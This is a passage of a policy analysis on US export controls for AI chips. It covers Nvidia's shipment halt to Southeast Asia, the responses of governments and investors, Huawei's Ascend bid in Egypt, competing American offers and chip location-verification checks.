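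The new rule's licence requirement applied at once, with a limited 30-day exception for qualifying shipments already on their way. Before sending a server to Johor, a supplier had to find out who ultimately owned the buyer, whether the buyer rented computing power to Chinese companies, and how much those companies used. For a supplier with many customers in the region, it was simplest to stop all shipments there and check the customers afterwards.

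Nvidia also had reason to be especially careful because American and Singaporean authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia partner, had diverted chips to China. A mistaken shipment in the same region would have been very embarrassing.

The halt may have gone further than the law required. American-owned data centres don't need the new country licence, and it is unclear whether Nvidia stopped their orders too. If it did, some of the lost sales would be due to Nvidia's caution rather than the licence requirement.

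### How governments and investors responded

Malaysia's government cooperated with the American limits and did not threaten to buy elsewhere. On 24 November, Washington put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, three of them listed under Malaysia. The Malaysian trade ministry then had the country's investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The ministry said that Malaysia "will not allow itself to be used as a channel to circumvent export controls" (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). It had also told data centres to comply with the American rules on AI chips.

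Singapore's government was similarly careful, saying it was studying the details of the rule (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). In a statement on 16 November, it called Singapore "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws. The government was also discussing the rule with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

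Malaysia has strong financial reasons to cooperate with the United States. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of the total. The United States was the largest foreign investor overall, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China and Singapore each contributed about 38 billion. A dispute with Washington would therefore put more investment at risk than one with Beijing, though Malaysia would be reluctant to lose investment from either country.

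Investors have become more selective. Samuel Tan, who heads a Malaysian property consultancy, told Mustaffa that projects could have trouble getting funding if they depend heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with the American rules. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

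That prediction probably overstates the effect of the rule. The same person explained that operators book large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, knowing they may pay a penalty if they don't use it. They reserve about half for Chinese clients. Some of those bookings might never have become working data centres anyway. Industry sources also expect less harm to data centres that already have a range of customers and services, and Malaysia hosts a good deal of computing for social media and online shopping.

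### Where the Chinese demand is going

No data-centre operator or government in the four countries is known to have ordered Ascend chips since the rule took effect. Two weeks is far too short to judge, especially since Huawei's Chinese customers are waiting more than a year for its newest chips. Huawei also approached buyers in Thailand in 2025, but it is unclear whether the talks led to anything.

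An operator with a building and a power contract but no chips has reason to consider any it can get, including Huawei's. But Huawei doesn't make enough chips to fill many such buildings. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to Johari Ghani, the trade minister. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a tenth of that power would run nearly 1.2 million chips, which is most of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

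A Chinese tenant has little reason to use Ascend chips in Johor when it could use them at home. Southeast Asia was attractive mainly because it had Nvidia chips that the tenant couldn't buy in China. Without them, Johor still offers land, electricity and shorter connections to users in the region, but the tenant would have to persuade Huawei to send scarce chips abroad.

The large Chinese tenants seem to be turning to suppliers at home. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, four people told Reuters (*Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs*, 2026). The companies are reacting partly to the limits on remote access and partly to American scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China. The amount isn't public, and Huawei will have to share it with other Chinese chipmakers.

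This is the clearest sign so far that the November rule helps Huawei. It has led customers of Western chips to plan to spend more on Chinese ones, as the market-share argument predicts. But these customers are Chinese, so no third country has switched. Their orders will also leave fewer Ascend chips for Malaysia or Thailand. Until Chinese factories can make more chips, the extra money may raise prices more than output, and the companies will probably have less computing power than they had planned.

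### Sales limits and location checks

Nvidia's halt is a good test of the market-share argument as applied to sales limits, because buyers in four countries had expected chips and now can't get them. If the halt lasts, some of them will have to wait, rent from an American cloud company or try another supplier. Ascend orders from buyers with no Chinese tenants would be strong evidence for the argument. If there were none after a year, Huawei's limited supply might be the reason, so it would help to know whether any buyers had asked Huawei for a quote.

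The halt is much weaker evidence of how buyers would respond to location checks. A Malaysian company that can't get a server has to change its plans, but one that only has to install monitoring software can keep them. Buyers who tolerate a halt without turning to Huawei would probably tolerate a check too, and even those who leave because of a halt might have accepted a check. There could be exceptions, such as a defence ministry that would rather wait a year for chips than let outsiders monitor them.

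Nvidia has made the effects harder to separate by announcing its tracking requirement four days after news of the halt. A Malaysian neocloud that bought from Huawei next year could be reacting to either. Comparing different buyers would help. South Africa, for example, is not on the list of countries that need a licence:

| Buyer | Needs an American licence | Covered by Nvidia's tracking requirement |
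| --- | --- | --- |
| Malaysian neocloud | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian ministry | Yes | Apparently not |
| South African neocloud | No | Yes |
| South African ministry | No | Apparently not |

If Malaysian ministries turned to Huawei and South African neoclouds didn't, the licence requirement would be the more likely cause. The reverse would suggest that tracking was the cause. Neoclouds generally find it harder than ministries to leave Nvidia, so the fairest comparisons are between the two countries' neoclouds and between their ministries.

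Location checks might also have been a milder way to address part of the problem behind the halt. BIS put the four countries on its list because it feared that chips would be moved to China. A check using a landmark in Singapore can't reliably distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Johor, but that precision isn't needed to show that the chip isn't in Shenzhen. BIS could have exempted buyers whose chips regularly passed such a check, much as it exempted American companies that file reports. A location system might cost $10 a chip, whereas an operator with 1,000 chips on order loses about $1.4 million in rental income for every month they are late.

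Such an exemption would have had gaps. Nvidia's attestation doesn't work on the H100 or H200, so buyers of those chips would have needed inspections instead. Location checks also don't show who is using a chip, so an operator with large Chinese tenants would still have needed a licence.

For a Malaysian hospital network that uses all its chips itself, a location check would almost certainly have been better than a halt. Telekom Malaysia's sovereign project is a harder case because a government that wants control over its own data may object more to the check. An American licence can delay delivery, but a location check continues for as long as the chips are in use.

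## Rival American and Chinese offers in Egypt, Brazil and other developing countries

Malaysia and the Gulf states are cautious about buying from Huawei because they have billions of dollars of American data-centre investment to protect. Egypt has much less to lose because American companies have never treated it as much of a market for AI infrastructure. In August 2026, Huawei offered the Egyptian government an AI system.

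### Huawei's bid in Egypt

Bloomberg reported on 26 August that Huawei had bid on a government tender for AI data centres. According to The Next Web, Huawei proposed a cloud of 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training models. Two smaller clusters for running trained models would use another 600 chips, either 950s or the older 910B. Huawei planned to build everything in 12 months.

Its partner is iFlytek, a Chinese speech and surveillance company that has also been on the Entity List since 2019. Their 102-page presentation offers software that identifies vehicles and people by checking them against a national population database, and a "one screen panoramic view of the city" for officials. One slide of video examples carries the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest* also lists military work among the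 intended uses.

By Epoch AI's performance figures, 2,008 Ascend 950s equal about 1,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 300 Nvidia B300s. That fits Bloomberg's estimate of a few hundred top Nvidia chips. Mohamed Azzam, a specialist in technology management, told Alhurra that the system was small by American standards but could support medium-sized government and business applications.

The Next Web identifies the training chip as the 950DT, the version with fast memory. Huawei is therefore offering Egypt a better chip than the 910B it offered in the Gulf in 2025. Huawei can probably deliver the 1,408 chips, because they are less than half a percent of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects it to make this year, and the 12-month schedule allows for some delay in production.

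Egypt has not disclosed the price. Azzam called Huawei's chips a less expensive alternative, and *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) says the bid is likely to be cheaper than any American one. That looks doubtful at the prices Chinese sellers were asking in September. If all 2,008 chips were Ascend 950DTs at $35,000 each, they would cost about $70 million, while 300 B300s with the same computing power would cost $12 million. Matching the Ascends' memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models, would take about 1,000 B300s, at a cost of $40 million. Huawei's bid would be cheaper than an American one only if Huawei gave a large discount or a Chinese bank lent on easy terms.

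### The American response and the Nvidia-based centre

When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about making a rival bid. Microsoft declined to comment, and Nvidia and AMD did not respond to Bloomberg. The Next Web found no confirmation that any of them had agreed to take part. According to Alhurra, it was still unclear on 31 August whether Egypt had received a formal American proposal.

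It was also unclear whether Washington would restrict how Egypt used American chips, which BIS could do through conditions on an export licence. Such restrictions might make Huawei's offer more attractive to Egypt's security services, even if the American system was faster.

Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September for his first visit in a decade. Egypt and China signed 25 agreements covering trade, technology and security (Hamzawy, *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi's Egypt Visit*, 2026). But on AI, the two presidents agreed only to "expand cooperation" and signed nothing concrete (The Peninsula, *Egypt moves to build $1 bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech*, 2026).

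A week after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data centre that would use Nvidia technology. Lee presents this as a win for Washington over Huawei, but the project appears to be separate from the tender.

Developing Telecoms' *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* describes a private venture between Vodafone's business arm, the Egyptian engineering company Elsewedy Electric, and Cassava Technologies, an African data-centre company. The communications ministry witnessed the signing and expects foreign investors to fund the venture. In a related agreement, Vodafone and Cassava will run the AI part of the data centre and rent out its chips. None of the three is among the companies the State Department approached, and Cassava's *Launch of Egypt’s First National AI Factory Through Vodafone Business Partnership* does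 not mention the tender.

The plan also predates Huawei's bid. In March 2025, Cassava already intended to install Nvidia chips in Egypt, according to NTU's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025). Competition with Huawei therefore did not prompt the project, though it may have encouraged the minister to promote it.

The Egyptian government was discussing a further project at the time. On 3 September the minister met a company called Heka Data and a group of American developers about a large data-centre hub, Business Today Egypt's *Egypt explores major data center, AI hub with US consortium* (2026) reports. The three are easy to confuse:

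| Project | Companies involved | Size | Latest known position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government tender | Huawei and iFlytek, with an American rival bid possible | 2,008 Ascends in Huawei's bid | No winner announced |
| Africa Data Centers Egypt | Vodafone, Elsewedy, Cassava | 20 megawatts over three years, later 200 | Agreement signed 8 September |
| Data-centre hub | Heka Data and American developers | Under discussion | Talks on 3 September |

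Egypt had not chosen a winner for the tender by 8 September, according to Thompson (2026), and does not appear to have announced one since.

The announced $1 billion cost of the Nvidia-based centre looks too low for 200 megawatts of AI chips. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, that much power could run 100,000 chips, which would cost $4 billion at $40,000 each. So either much of the centre will hold ordinary servers, or the $1 billion leaves out most of the chips. By the same estimate, chips for the 20-megawatt first phase would cost $400 million, twice the $200 million announced for it.

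Cassava's plans for Africa give a better idea of how many chips Egypt might get. Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700m AI data centre rollout across Africa* reports that Cassava will install 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco over three to four years. An even split would give Egypt 3,000. If each GPU were at least as fast as an H100, Egypt's share would have three times the computing power of Huawei's proposed system.

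The private centre could still take some business from Huawei, because ministries could rent Nvidia chips there for translation or processing tax records. But it would be a poor substitute for a military computing centre that the state wanted to own.

### Why Egypt might buy from Huawei

American restrictions do not obviously explain Egypt's interest in Huawei. Egypt has needed a licence for AI chips since 2023, but theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target* argues that this had not been much of a barrier, because American companies were selling so little there. Cassava also planned an Nvidia site despite the requirement.

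Huawei had spent years building its business in Egypt. In 2024 it opened a cloud region in Cairo (a group of data centres that serves the surrounding area) and promised to invest $300 million over five years, according to Alhurra. That September, Egypt and China announced five technology agreements, which included worker training, chip design research and an open Arabic language model. Huawei promoted its large AI systems at an event in Egypt before the tender became public, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit*.

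So if Egypt chose Huawei, the reason might be the absence of American companies more than American rules. Azzam, who gives the rules more weight, told Alhurra that Ascend chips might be easier to obtain as Washington limits access to American ones, and that restrictions could lead developing countries to accept slower non-American systems. This is plausible, especially if Egyptian officials expected a licence to take a long time. But they have not publicly given that reason, and no one has reported that Egypt was refused a large Nvidia order before it invited bids.

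Egypt also has diplomatic reasons to buy from both sides. Hamzawy argues that Egypt is diversifying its partnerships "without binding itself to a patron superpower" and will not give up its military and diplomatic ties with the United States for China. A Huawei system for the government and Nvidia chips in a private centre would fit that policy.

The United Arab Emirates got better terms by siding with the United States. After G42 removed Huawei's equipment, Washington moved the UAE into a group of trusted countries in July 2026, and Emirati buyers no longer needed individual licences for top chips, according to theCUBE Research. That is a considerable reward if the status survived the November rule. Egypt has less reason to expect the same treatment because it can't invest nearly as much in American AI as the UAE.

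### Brazil's two supercomputers

Brazil is already buying from both countries. The Next Web reports that it is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American, but does not name the chips in either. The same article says that nobody had yet confirmed an Ascend export, so the Chinese machine might not use Ascend, or its chips might not have arrived by August.

Brazil needed no American licence when it made these plans, so a licence requirement can't have driven it to a Chinese supplier. However, the national cap in the Diffusion Rule may have made a second supplier look prudent. Two suppliers also give Brazil more bargaining power and some protection if either government cuts off deliveries, though its engineers may have to maintain both kinds of system.

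American companies lose much less market share from a split purchase than from a complete switch. They still make a sale, and Brazilian researchers can keep using American software. Over time, some researchers might move to the Chinese machine if it is less crowded or cheaper to use.

Brazil has been on the list of destinations that require an export licence since 19 November. Any chips still due for the American machine may now need BIS approval, unless an American company owns the machine. If BIS delayed those chips and Brazil then gave its next contract to the Chinese supplier, that would support the argument far better than the original decision to build two machines.

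In June 2026 Mark Chen, who runs Huawei's cloud business in Latin America, said the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in its cloud and AI services there. He gave no timeline and said the Ascend 950 family was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

Chen was describing a rental service, which could keep customers' data in the region if Huawei put the chips in a local data centre. But three months later Eric Xu said supply was limited, so Latin American customers seem unlikely to get many Ascends soon.

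### Deployments in Africa and Central Asia

Nvidia has a clear lead in confirmed African deliveries. Intelligent CIO Africa reports that Nvidia supplied 3,000 GPUs to Cassava's centre in South Africa. That is more chips than Huawei offered Egypt, with far more computing power. TechMoran's *Cassava Technologies Deploys NVIDIA-powered AI Factory in South Africa* confirms that the centre has opened.

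There is no confirmed Ascend deployment in Africa or Central Asia. Huawei says it is supplying some chips to several unnamed countries, so small deployments may exist. theCUBE Research lists Nigeria, Pakistan, Indonesia, Vietnam and Morocco as considering deals like Egypt's, but gives no details of any offer.

Diplomatic relations may determine which of these countries get chips while supply is short. A person familiar with Huawei's approach told Bloomberg that the company's strategy in Africa largely follows Beijing's relations with each government, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, which carried the report. Huawei has been seeking education and healthcare work in Kenya and Egypt.

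American offers can also fail for reasons unrelated to export controls. Microsoft's $1 billion data-centre project in Kenya collapsed in May 2026 because the country lacked the electricity infrastructure, theCUBE Research reports. Huawei would face the same grid, but a system of 2,000 chips might need only about 4 megawatts. Many countries' grids may support only a small system, which suits a supplier with few chips to spare. Nvidia chips would do the same arithmetic on much less power, though, so a small American system would suit a weak grid even better if somebody offered one.

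### The American AI Exports Program

The United States makes its offers mainly through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. The program promotes "full-stack" packages, in which one group of companies supplies everything a customer needs to use AI. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) lists the parts as AI computers, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. A health ministry could buy a working system for its clinics without choosing and connecting the parts itself. Huawei and iFlytek are offering Egypt much the same convenience.

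The programme has two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium must cover every part of the package and keep an offer ready for any country. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one opportunity and supplies only what that deal requires. The Commerce Secretary selects proposals after consulting the State and Energy departments and others.

The executive order directs federal agencies to support the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political-risk insurance and feasibility studies. It does not guarantee any of these to a particular buyer. When Bloomberg asked about Egypt, the State Department pointed to the programme but would not say whether federal money was available.

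By August 2026 the programme had produced no deals. It was more than a year old, but the Commerce Department only began accepting proposals on 1 April 2026, for 90 days. This left companies about two months after the deadline to turn a proposal into a contract. The slow start is a bigger problem in Egypt, where Huawei had already submitted a detailed bid with a delivery date. An American consortium would first have to agree on its members, then find finance and obtain an export licence.

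According to Fudan University, a draft BIS rule that leaked in March 2026 would have given limited exemptions to purchases of fewer than 1,000 GB300s, subject to checks on the buyer. An order just under that limit could supply a system more than three times as powerful as the one Huawei offered Egypt. The government withdrew the draft within days, so a small Egyptian order still needs a licence.

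### The comparison with telecoms equipment

Huawei became the world's largest telecoms equipment supplier partly by making small first sales in countries that its Western rivals neglected. The Next Web sees Huawei's bid in Egypt as the same strategy. If the comparison holds, the 2,008 chips could be much more important than their computing power alone would make them, because the government would give later orders to the supplier whose system it already had.

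Cheap credit helped greatly in Huawei's earlier success. theCUBE Research cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that put Chinese state support for Huawei at up to $75 billion, a total Huawei disputes. The support included more than $30 billion in credit lines from two Chinese state banks for Huawei's customers. Analysts said it let the company undercut its rivals by about 30%.

China could easily offer such credit again. Even at full Chinese prices, the chips for Egypt would cost less than 0.3% of those earlier credit lines. Nobody has reported a loan offer for the Egyptian project, but a state bank could finance dozens of similar projects.

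A 30% discount would achieve less with AI chips, however. The 950DT would need a discount of about 43% to match the B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar, and about 83% to match it on computing power per dollar. A government that wants a showcase could pay for such discounts, but they would be hard to present as ordinary competition.

Huawei has the local presence it needs in Egypt. It has worked there for 25 years and trained 10,000 developers, according to theCUBE Research. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, notes that North African governments hope Chinese digital projects will create good jobs for unemployed graduates. Offering training may therefore win support that a faster chip would not.

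The biggest difference from telecoms is supply, which matters because early sales can build a lead only if the supplier can fill later orders. A small telecoms contract was useful to Huawei because a larger one could follow, and until 2020 TSMC could make its chips. Huawei now has a waiting list of more than a year in China for its latest AI chips. If Egypt liked its first 2,000 Ascends and ordered 50,000 more, Huawei would have to divert most of them from Chinese customers.

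Telecoms equipment also follows shared technical standards, so a phone works on a network whether Huawei or the Swedish company Ericsson built it. AI chips have no equally complete standard, so customers switching to Huawei have to convert their software. This makes Huawei's first sale harder, but would make the next one easier because customers would have to convert their software again to leave. Azzam told Alhurra that changing suppliers later could require major investment and rebuilding some systems, and that buyers of Western technology run the same risk.

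Washington is trying to block Ascend before it has many foreign users. Most of Huawei's telecoms customers installed its equipment before the United States began pressing allies to remove it, and by then replacing it was expensive. Ascend buyers know about the American warning from the start, and it could deter some of the first customers, whose experience Huawei needs to persuade others.

### What these buyers ask for

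Finance may matter more to Egypt than either chip's performance. Its external debt exceeds $165 billion and its programme with the International Monetary Fund ends this month, according to theCUBE Research. Hamzawy reports that wars in the region have cut revenue from the Suez Canal, one of Egypt's main sources of foreign currency, by more than 60%. During Xi's visit, Egypt and China agreed to trade more in their own currencies, which would reduce Egypt's need for dollars.

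theCUBE Research concludes that an American bid priced in dollars could not compete without a cheap loan. It also asserts that Huawei's offer is in a currency Egypt can obtain, but the terms are not public, and the author's company sells advice on this kind of decision. The general point about dollars is still persuasive. The Nvidia-based centre avoids much of the problem, because foreign investors are expected to pay for it and Egyptian users would only have to rent the chips.

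Huawei also proposed to finish sooner, in 12 months, whereas the first phase of the Nvidia-based centre will take three years. But Huawei has never completed a confirmed Ascend project abroad, so it has no track record to support that schedule.

Every supplier in Egypt promises control of data, but they mean different things by it. Vodafone and Cassava emphasise keeping data in Egypt, and ITWeb Africa's *Egypt unveils major data-centre investment* lists strengthening data sovereignty among the partners' stated aims. Mohamed Magdy, a cybersecurity consultant, told Alhurra that sovereignty requires more than keeping servers in the country, because Egypt would also need control over the software, encryption keys and system updates. A buyer could ask either Huawei or an American supplier for that control, but neither country's chips provide it automatically.

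The Egyptian officials, companies and experts quoted in this coverage do not mention location checks when they discuss the projects. The closest thing to an objection comes from researchers at Fudan University in China, who warn that compulsory location verification could let American regulators trace a foreign research institute's servers. They describe data centres under such supervision as being treated like an American "enclave". That argument may help Huawei sell its chips, but it is not evidence that buyers in Egypt or Brazil share the concern.

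Location checks could still be a problem in the Egyptian tender, because the military is among the intended users. Nvidia's tracking requirement can't have prompted the tender, since Nvidia announced it three months after Huawei's bid became public. But the requirement probably covers Cassava, which rents out Nvidia chips. Egyptian ministries that rent from Cassava would be using monitored chips in a centre advertised as sovereign. Their willingness to do so would be some of the first direct evidence of whether such buyers object to monitoring.
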